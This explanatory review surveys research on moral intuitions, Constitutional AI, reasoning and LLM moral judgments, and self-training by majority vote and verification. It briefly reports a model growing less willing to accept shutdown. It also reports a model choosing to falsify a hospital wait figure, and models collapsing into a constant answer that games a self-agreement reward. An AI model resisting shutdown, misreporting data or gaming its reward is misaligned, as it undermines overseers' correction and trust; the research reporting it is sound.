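People may have a sensible reason to answer differently when the wording changes. If they read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", the certain option is more attractive in that version. But people's answers about a second disaster moved towards those typical of the wording they had seen first, which this explanation doesn't predict.

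The evidence about principles is weaker. In 2015, philosophers endorsed double effect at nearly the same rate in both orders (59% and 62%). Only 66 of them took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to confirm or rule out the earlier result. The effect of order on judgments about particular cases is better established, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) notes that later studies have confirmed it.

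A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel replied that this might reduce the effect, or increase it by making people try harder to be consistent. He added that even if their answers stabilised, they might do so "in the wrong kind of way".

### Prompting people to think harder

Some philosophers dismiss experiments on ordinary people's intuitions because participants answer too quickly. They expect careful thought to bring those answers closer to philosophers' answers. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tested this in five experiments with 1,803 people, using agreement with philosophers as the standard.

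Their four cases were about knowledge and language rather than morals. In one, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that has been broken for days but happens to be right. Philosophers mostly say that she doesn't know the time, but many other people say she does. In another, a student hesitantly gives the correct date in an exam. Most philosophers think you can't know something without believing it, but more than 80% of people said she knew the date and only about 30% said she believed it.

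Kneer and colleagues encouraged reflection in four ways. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds, some expected double pay for a right answer, some expected to justify their answers, and some first solved a mathematical puzzle. In 18 comparisons with people who had no such prompt, the researchers count two changes in answers, both away from the philosophers' view. Only the change with extra pay in the clock case was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.004). If the 18 comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one result that strong about 7% of the time. People who chose to take longer, or who said they enjoyed analytical thinking, did not consistently answer differently from others.

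These experiments could have missed small effects, but those would not close gaps as large as the one between 80% and 30%. Kneer and colleagues suggest that people change an answer when they can see for themselves that it is mistaken, and otherwise use the time to justify it. This explanation fits the trick-question results, where writing a justification helped people notice careless errors. It fits the trolley results less well, because people told to reflect judged those cases differently.

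Defenders of reflection reply that they mean more than a minute's thought. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, for example, has in mind a dialogue in which someone varies the examples and draws out the implications of each answer. In a 2013 paper described by Daily Nous, Valerie Tiberius argues that analysing one's reasons matters less than fitting one's values and needs into a coherent whole.

Kneer and colleagues accept that they didn't test these longer kinds of reflection, but reply that philosophers usually judge a case before comparing it with others, and that defenders still have to show that a longer process removes bias. The defenders are right that we can learn little about months of thought from a 15-second or 60-second delay. But 77% of the philosophers in the 2015 trolley study already knew about both the trolley problem and double effect, and they still showed bias despite any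 earlier thinking they had done about them.

### Constitutional AI

Developers have trained models on revised value judgments even though philosophers haven't settled what makes one such judgment better than another. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this, using written principles instead of an answer key.

They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would answer harmful requests. The first stage works like this:

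1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, it recommends a hacking app.
2. It criticises its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Here the criticism is that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the problem, then repeats the criticism and rewriting with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
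4. Fine-tuning teaches a fresh model to give the rewritten answers straight away, along with ordinary helpful answers to other prompts.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model chooses the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices, together with 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, train a preference model, whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. People did not judge harmfulness for either stage, though the researchers wrote the principles and some examples.

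Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, tested the models by talking to them and choosing between pairs of replies. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. After the first stage, the model was less harmful than the original helpful model, but more harmful than one trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the second stage, it was less harmful than either and almost never evasive.

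The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Over all four revisions, harmlessness scores from a preference model trained on human judgments kept improving, but helpfulness scores fell. The written criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and for large models, skipping them made little difference. So the improvement probably came mostly from the instruction to remove harmful content, which the model had not received when it first answered. Revision had helped for a similar reason in the writing task where only the second prompt stated the full requirements.

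Bai and colleagues had models judge which of two answers was better. Reasoning step by step made larger models more accurate on 438 test comparisons for which the researchers had chosen the better answer. But it also made them almost certain of nearly every verdict, and training on those verdicts produced more extreme replies. The researchers got better results by limiting the stated probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so a verdict held with 99% confidence was kept but counted as 60%.

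The crowdworkers' choices depended partly on their instructions. Bai and colleagues told them to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. In earlier work, crowdworkers had chosen the more harmless reply, and the model trained on human judgments of harm had a much larger lead over the purely helpful one. Ratings collected under a particular instruction can't establish that the instruction or the 16 principles were right. The researchers had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should redo them.

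Too much training also made the replies worse. Some became overly harsh, and others added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", even when the question was whether white people are superior.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026. It replaces the earlier list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Under it, Claude should generally avoid undermining appropriate human oversight even when this conflicts with its other ethical aims, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This gives people a chance to correct a model whose values are settled but wrong.

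### Longer reasoning and models' moral judgments

More reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4 less willing to accept being shut down, but it seems to change few verdicts on ordinary moral questions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off or at its minimum, then with more. Each model answered each scenario three times in each setting and named the ethical theory behind its answer. The table compares the most common answers in the two settings.

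| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Models changed their explanations more often than their verdicts, which resembles Kneer and colleagues' account of what people do. However, when a model answered the same question repeatedly in the same setting, its verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the theory it named varied on up to 22, so some of the changes are probably noise. Claude's 33 tokens are also too few to be much of a test of long reasoning.

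On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without extra reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with it. Madur treats this as suggestive because it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Caution is also warranted because scenarios chosen for disagreement tend to show less of it on any second attempt, with or without extra reasoning. Agreement fell on the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed, because one model differed from the rest on four of them. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement hardly changed.

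Reasoning may make judgments more consistent when irrelevant details change. Madur varied facts such as a person's race, religion or nationality in ten sets of otherwise identical scenarios. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in three sets without reasoning and one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two inconsistent sets to one, and the other two models stayed at one. Three models therefore improved, but by only one or two sets each.

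In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a model's own judgment as the standard. He planned in advance how to test whether small open models act as they say a person should. In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana's hospital will receive a bonus that pays for her job if she reports an average emergency wait below 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes. When asked what Dana should do, the model OLMo-3-7B consistently chose the honest figure. When told that it was Dana and had to reply with a single letter, it chose to enter 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

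OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that qualified for the comparison. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar gap, but three other models showed no detectable gap. When OLMo-3 and Llama reasoned about the stakes before acting, they chose the forbidden action less often than when they first did an equally long task unrelated to morals. The models had been free to reason when they judged what Dana should do, so part of the original gap may come from comparing a quick action with a considered judgment.

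Reblitz-Richardson then tested situations in which following a written rule would harm someone who was not present. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and another model, GPT-OSS-20B, towards following the rule. Llama moved towards contacting the person who could approve an exception, and the effect was about a seventh as large as before. Training OLMo-3 on the choices it makes after reasoning would probably make it follow written rules more reliably, even when doing so would hurt people.

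## Training a model on the majority of its own answers

When a question has a definite answer that the developer doesn't know, the developer can use a majority vote over the model's own attempts as the training target. On mathematics problems, this raises accuracy a great deal at first. With longer training, accuracy usually falls again, sometimes almost to zero, even as the model's answers increasingly agree with one another. Researchers call such a lasting fall "collapse".

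### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the very questions that would later test them, without using the answers. They call this test-time reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program finds the most frequent final answer, which becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct.
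3. The program keeps 32 of the 64 for training and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the next round starts with a fresh vote by the updated model.

The table shows how often a single answer was right. AMC is an American mathematics contest, easier than AIME.

| Model and questions | Before training | After training |
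|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo, AIME 2024 | 0.8% | 0% |

Training made models' single answers more accurate than their original majority votes. For a small Qwen model on AMC, the difference was more than 20 percentage points. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to taking a new vote in each round, since a better model produces better labels.

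Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the same small model got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right and 22.3% of the hardest, a strangely small gap if it was limited by mathematical ability. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right, compared with 39.2% on the hardest level. The model may have learned mainly to finish its answers and state them in the expected form.

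At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority vote produced the right label for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. For example, suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem. One is right, two are the same wrong number, and the other seven are seven different wrong numbers. The vote picks the repeated wrong number, but the other seven wrong answers still earn 0, so seven of the ten rewards are correct.

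Zuo and colleagues see this as a reason why the method tolerates bad labels. The 92% overstates that tolerance, because the three incorrect rewards do the most damage. They make the repeated wrong number more likely and the right answer less likely. The tolerance also disappears as the model becomes more consistent. Once 95 of 100 answers are the same wrong number, at least 95 of the rewards are wrong.

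### What each update does to the majority answer

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out what this reward does over many rounds. Several of them helped develop the method.

Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the majority answer to a question. Training tries to maximise

average reward − *β* × (distance from a reference model),

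where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a small *β* allows large changes. If one round of training reached the exact maximum, the new probability would be

*p*′ = *p*·e^(1/*β*) / (*p*·e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*).

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), by e^(1/*β*). Whether that answer is right makes no difference. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.40, the right answer has 0.35, and *β* is 1:

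| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which the model is rewarded for a popular wrong answer and that answer's share of the vote grows each round.

The calculation takes the current model as the new reference in every round. If the original model remained the reference, the best value of *p* in this example would stay at 0.64 however long training continued. That would give little protection at the settings people use. Most of the experiments by He and colleagues had no penalty, and when they added one, *β* was 0.005, which would multiply the odds by e^200 in a single full update. Real training moves only part of the way towards a full update in each round.

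He et al. call the process sharpening, because training makes the model more certain of answers it already favoured. They state a theorem that *p* approaches 1 and that 1 − *p* is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/*β*) each round. The theorem as stated assumes that the majority answer never changes and that *p* rises in every round.

However, *p* can rise every round without approaching 1. It could go from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, never reaching 0.60. The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that every real update covers at least a fixed fraction *η* of the distance to the full update. If each update covers exactly that fraction, then as *p* nears 1, each round multiplies 1 − *p* by about 1 − *η*(1 − e^(−1/*β*)). With *β* = 1 and *η* = 0.01, 1 − *p* shrinks by about 0.6% per round, compared with 63% at the theorem's rate, which is exact only when every update is a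 full one.

The stronger assumption seems reasonable for single problems. He et al. trained a model on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts at each step. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

The theorem explains sharpening but not collapse. Suppose a model's single answers are right 40% of the time and its majority answers are right on 55% of the questions. If the majority answers never change, training makes the model give them every time, and its accuracy on those questions rises to 55%. For accuracy to fall almost to zero, the majority answers must change from right to wrong, which the first assumption rules out.

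### From early gains to collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 competition problems, with rewards based on the model's majority votes in one experiment and on the answer key in another. On AIME and AMC problems, the model trained on majority votes at first matched or outperformed the one trained on the answer key, but its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising.

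They looked for settings that would prevent collapse. When they updated the model after every question instead of after every 64, it collapsed within 20 steps. With 32 attempts per question, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 attempts, within 220. Models making 8 or fewer attempts lasted for a full pass through the data. The penalty with *β* = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

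Using more votes brings collapse sooner, and He and colleagues think this is because larger votes strengthen the push towards the majority answer. More votes do make the majority more reliable, but training on each majority answer changes the model that votes next, whereas averaging a person's guesses leaves the person unchanged.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found a similar pattern with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On training sets of 12,000 and 919 problems, training on majority votes worked about as well as training with the answer key, although accuracy on the larger set collapsed after more than two passes. On the DAPO problems, accuracy with majority votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while accuracy with the answer key kept rising slowly. The best model trained on votes reached about 75% of the final accuracy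 achieved with the answer key.

After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text and then gave the same final answer to almost every problem. This suggests that it had found a way to earn the maximum reward without solving anything, since a model that gives the same number every time always agrees with itself. The theorem does not cover this case, because the model's majority answers have changed.

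Shafayat and colleagues also tried labeling each problem once, by majority vote of the original model's answers, and keeping those labels throughout training. This made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. The result fits their explanation, because a model that gives the same answer to every problem gets very little reward if the labels can't change to match it.

Training on fixed labels can also fail. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues collected answers to 1,024 problems once and then made 1,024 updates without collecting any more. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all three sets of test problems fell to zero.

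Training can also be unstable when the reward comes from outside the model. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen models on programming tasks with rewards from an automatic code grader. Accuracy peaked within tens of steps and then fell, sometimes nearly to zero. Some of the collapses seen with majority votes may therefore come from unstable training rather than bad labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' comparison, though, models improved steadily when trained with the answer key but not when trained with majority votes.

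### Rewarding confidence directly

A developer can also skip the vote and reward the model for being certain. He and colleagues compared four rewards of this kind with majority voting, and training went wrong in different ways:

| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most frequent answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
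| Probability | A high probability for the text as a whole | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Repetitive text |

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so short answers tend to score higher. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a text of 100 tokens scores 0.37 and one of 200 tokens scores 0.13. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but the model can then raise its score by repeating a phrase, because repeated words are easy to predict.

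He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable for all these rewards, but their results are a little more mixed. When they varied the number of attempts per question, self-certainty stayed stable in every run, though it hardly improved the model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested both kinds of reward on five models and six sets of questions. Rewarding low entropy led to collapse in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, while majority voting led to collapse in 3. Voting on final answers seems safer, perhaps because the model can't raise its score only by changing the style or length of its text.

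### Training on one problem at a time

To see whether such training corrects mistakes or only makes the model surer of them, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. On 22 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. Two preferred answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

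Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-scoring attempt was usually wrong and trained the model on each one alone. Each time, the model learned to solve the same two other problems, which it had previously got wrong. Those two had also changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were probably unusually easy to correct.

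### Small training sets and wrong labels

Collapse also depends on how many different problems the model sees. He and colleagues trained models on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps each. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. When they repeated this with three random samples, training on 32 problems never led to collapse and training on 512 always did. Training directly on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable.

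Both research groups think a model can earn the reward on a small set of problems by settling on one answer to each. Once it does, every attempt earns the same reward and training barely changes the model. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which its answers still vary, so a shortcut that works on all of them becomes more valuable. In line with this, the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

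He and colleagues then picked 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, usually with more than 40% of the vote. After 100 training steps, none of the labels was right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

This makes a few bad labels less worrying, but it also makes the early gains harder to interpret. If wrong answers can teach a model to do better on other problems, the model must be learning something besides the answers. An earlier analysis discussed by He and colleagues attributes the first gains to learning the right output format. That explanation fits here, because a wrong answer that is complete and correctly formatted can teach format as well as a right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues also mention earlier work that found improvements even with spurious rewards.

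Using a small set of problems doesn't always prevent collapse. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, two of the five models collapsed when trained with majority voting on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Those two started with 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy, so they had almost no right answers to reinforce.

### When confidence tracks correctness

The vote gives the right label when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. More attempts help only if this is already true. On a question with two possible answers, if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time with 9 attempts and about 98% with 101. If each attempt has a 40% chance, those figures become 27% and 2%.

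Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore separate two sources of error: chance, when a vote over only a few attempts misses the model's usual answer, and bias, when the usual answer is wrong. As with averaging guesses, more attempts reduce only chance errors, so even an answer with 95% of the vote can be wrong.

Their own method makes smaller changes when the vote is close, so it addresses only the first kind of error. It did at least as well as the best competing method in 24 of the 30 combinations, although every method collapsed in two of those 24. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly accepts a label only when agreement is strong. Such rules can filter out labels with weak agreement, but they will still accept a wrong answer when agreement on it is strong.

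The type of question also matters. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can scatter widely, and the right one may win with a small share of the vote. On a multiple-choice test, wrong answers are limited to a few options, which may be why Zuo and colleagues found much smaller gains on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, than on the mathematics contests.

The results on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, show how much can go wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained on all 1,351 questions with majority votes:

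| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.5% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 76.1% |

The two models that started with the highest accuracy improved, and the other three got worse. Five models are too few to establish an accuracy threshold, and a model with low accuracy on single answers may still give good majority answers. But we would expect this pattern if voting amplifies whatever answers the model already tends to give.

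A developer can check this before training by running the vote on a few hundred questions with an answer key. The share of questions where the majority answer is correct is roughly the accuracy the model would reach through sharpening alone. Comparing accuracy between large and narrow majorities would also show whether the model is right more often when it is more certain.

### Measures that warn of collapse

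He and colleagues suggest a different test, the Model Collapse Step. They train a model on its own majority votes, with settings that make it collapse quickly, and count the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards match those an answer key would give. Among the seven models tested, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for ordinary training on every model.

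The test needs an answer key, contrary to the researchers' claim, because by their own definition someone has to know which rewards are right to see when they stop being right. The evidence is also weaker than a sample of seven models might suggest. Three of the models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups.

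The novelty measure from the 15-round experiment by Wang and colleagues is based on how hard each round's text is to predict, and it works without an answer key. In six different self-training methods, this measure fell below the researchers' warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. More familiar measures, such as the variety of words in the output, gave no clear warning.

That experiment gives another reason to think that collapse involves more than sharpening. Between the fourth round and the last, the accuracy of single answers fell from 43.0% to 28.9%. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell by almost half. If the model had only come to give its usual answers more often, it would also have lost variety, but the accuracy of its single answers should have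 moved closer to that of its majority vote.

Using the novelty measure to decide when to stop gave an average accuracy of 46.3% across the methods, compared with 39.0% without stopping. Using the test answers to choose the best round would have added only 0.8 points.

Training on easier problems can also delay collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the easiest third of the DAPO problems, chosen either by the original model's accuracy or by how often it gave its most common answer. Both versions kept improving over three passes and became about as accurate as a model trained on the full set with the answer key. The second method needs no answer key, but it relies on large majorities usually being right.

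A small set of problems with known answers is enough to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and checked the model's accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on these problems as on the other test sets, so stopping there kept most of the gain from training on majority votes.

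## Keeping only answers that pass an external check

Shafayat and colleagues used problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, but their model still learned from its own votes. A developer who can check every answer independently can instead train only on the answers that pass. The model's later answers then don't have to be better on average than its first ones.

Suppose a model reworks 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. A check that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would accept 285 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so 89% of the 320 accepted answers would be right.

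Keeping only the answers that pass the check works even if thinking again makes the model's answers worse. If 400 of its first answers had been right, its later answers would be worse on average, but the accepted ones would still be right far more often than the unchecked first answers. The developer could also check the first answers, and 93% of those that passed would be right. So the extra thinking is worth doing only if it solves questions that the first attempts missed.

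In general, let *q* be the share of answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that the check accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = *qs*/(*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

The check multiplies the odds of a right answer, *q*/(1 − *q*), by *s*/*f*, which is 19 in the example. The table keeps *s* at 95% and varies *q* and *f*.

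| Right before the check | Wrong answers accepted | Right after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 45% |
| 30% | 5% | 89% |
| 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |

A good average can hide poor results on hard questions. Suppose half the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard, and 58% of the answers to the easy ones are right but only 2% of the answers to the hard ones. Overall, 30% of the answers are still right before the check, and 89% of the accepted answers are right. But accepted answers to hard questions make up about a tenth of the training data, and only 28% of them are right.

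### Learning from search in Hex and Go

Board games provide the clearest successes, because a program can work out exactly what follows from a move and who has won. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced a method called expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network chooses moves at once, while a slower search program simulates thousands of continuations. They take turns improving each other:

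1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The search program looks for the best move in each position.
3. The network learns to predict what the search program will choose.
4. The search program uses the new network to decide which moves to explore first, and the cycle repeats.

Anthony and colleagues began with a search program that simulated 10,000 games per move. A network they trained won 87 of 162 games against this program without searching. When they used the network to guide the search, the new program won 97% of its games against the old one. With twice as many simulations but no network, the old program would have won only 56% against its original version.

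The choice of training target also mattered. One network learned to predict only the move the search program had chosen, while another learned to predict the share of simulations that went to each move. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games). A network trained on the shares is penalized only slightly for confusing two moves of similar strength, so its training can focus on positions where the choice matters.

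AlphaGo Zero used the same kind of loop for the game of Go, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random play and knew only the rules. For each position, the network gives a probability *p* to every move and a forecast *v* of the result. A search guided by the network then produces better move probabilities, *π*. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

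(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term makes the forecast closer to the real result, and the second makes the network's moves more like those of the search.

AlphaGo Zero learned from the moves of both the winning and losing sides, whereas the developer in the opening example discards failures. The rules of Go affected training by correcting the forecasts, and the corrected forecasts then steered later searches towards better moves.

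After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, choosing moves without search, was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion using search. The network had learned a great deal from training on the results of search, but its judgment after searching was still much better than its first judgment, by 2,130 points.

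### Reasoning that reaches the right answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a similar loop for written reasoning. They gave GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it reason through questions with known answers. They kept each chain of thought that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on those chains, and repeated the process with the new model.

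This loop stalls when the model can't solve any new questions, because a failed attempt adds nothing to the training data. So after each failure, the researchers showed the model the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They left this hint out of the training example, so it looked as if the model had found the answer unaided.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from a few examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
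| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone. Hints helped less on GSM8K, where they produced usable reasoning for only 0.5% of the training questions, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA. They helped most at the start of an addition experiment, where one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%.

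This check covers only the final answer, so it also accepts bad reasoning that happens to end correctly. If a model reasons soundly on 40% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest, it will guess correctly on another 12% of the questions. As a result, 23% of the accepted chains will contain no sound reasoning. On yes-or-no questions, the figure would be 43%. Zelikman and colleagues considered filtering out bad reasoning in such cases an open problem.

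They found chains of this kind among the right answers to CommonsenseQA. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have a certain property, then asserted without explanation that its chosen option had it. Hints could make this worse, since a model that already has the answer can work backwards to a justification, as people can when they explain a preference. But models trained with hints did better on new questions, so the benefit seems to have outweighed the harm in these experiments.

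Making more varied attempts was a poor substitute for hints. When the researchers made the model's choice of words more random, it reached more right answers, but more of them came from incorrect reasoning. Models trained on these attempts were consistently worse. On addition problems, the written working became meaningless and learning stalled.

### Programs, proofs and calculations

In programming and formal mathematics, a computer can check much more than a final answer. He and colleagues describe several systems from 2025 that rely on this:

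| System | Task | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Writing programs | Running the programs against tests |
| AlphaProof | Proving theorems | Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof |
| LADDER | Solving integrals | Comparing numerical values at sample points |

In each case, checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. A mathematician might spend years finding a proof that Lean could check in seconds. These systems also need little or no human labelling. Absolute Zero gets its reference answers by running programs, and AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a program had translated into Lean's formal language.

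He and colleagues argue that such checks can support much longer training than majority votes, because a proof checker stays just as reliable when proofs become more sophisticated.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Some questions have no cheap external check, but a model may still be better at judging answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this difference with the generation-verification gap:

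gap = accuracy of the answers the check favours − accuracy of all the answers.

In the opening example, the gap is 89 − 30 = 59 percentage points. A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement.

In one study, models wrote 128 answers to each question and then judged them, for example by scoring them out of 10. Every model tested gave 10 more often than any other score, so the models tended to favour their own work.

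Self-checking barely improved accuracy on factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41.5% of them correctly, and checking its own answers raised this by less than 0.3 percentage points. Checking a factual answer, like checking one in materials science, takes nearly as much knowledge as producing it.

The results on small sudoku puzzles were more surprising. Checking a finished grid is much easier than solving the puzzle, since it mostly means looking for repeated digits. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained nothing from checking its solutions, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved from 8.8% to 25.8%. A check that is easy in principle helps only if the model can carry it out, and Song and colleagues suspect that models see few examples of sudoku checking in their training data.

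Repeating the process brought less and less benefit. When the researchers trained models on the arithmetic answers they had approved, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format, so the rise in accuracy overstated what the models had gained from checking.

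### A model checking its own sums

He and colleagues tested self-checking as a training reward on Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can be combined to reach 46 as 25 + 7 × 3. Four numbers can form up to 7,680 expressions, but checking one takes a few lines of arithmetic.

The model wrote an expression, then followed a checklist to decide whether it was valid. A valid expression had to use only the given numbers, use each of them once and equal the target.

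He and colleagues present this as an example of an external reward, but the model did most of the checking itself. The researchers wrote the checklist, and a separate scoring program determined which expressions were correct. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but they appear to have used this program to measure progress and to train a comparison model, while the main model's reward was its own true-or-false verdict.

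Training on these verdicts worked much better than rewarding the model's confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model had begun to write incorrect expressions that its own check wrongly accepted. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of truly correct expressions kept rising.

This worked better when the model could already follow instructions. Qwen3-1.7B, which had been trained to do so, improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and succeeded with either of two checklists. Its base version, without that training, succeeded with only one. The result is encouraging for arithmetic, which models can check, but gives little reason to expect the same for factual questions.

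### A programming model that improved and then collapsed

The programming models Lin trained in 2026 collapsed even though an automatic grader set their rewards. In one run, Lin trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 200 steps on programming-contest problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 programs for one problem. The grader ran them on test inputs and gave a reward of 1 to each program that passed every test and 0 to the others. The pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to near zero by the end of the run.

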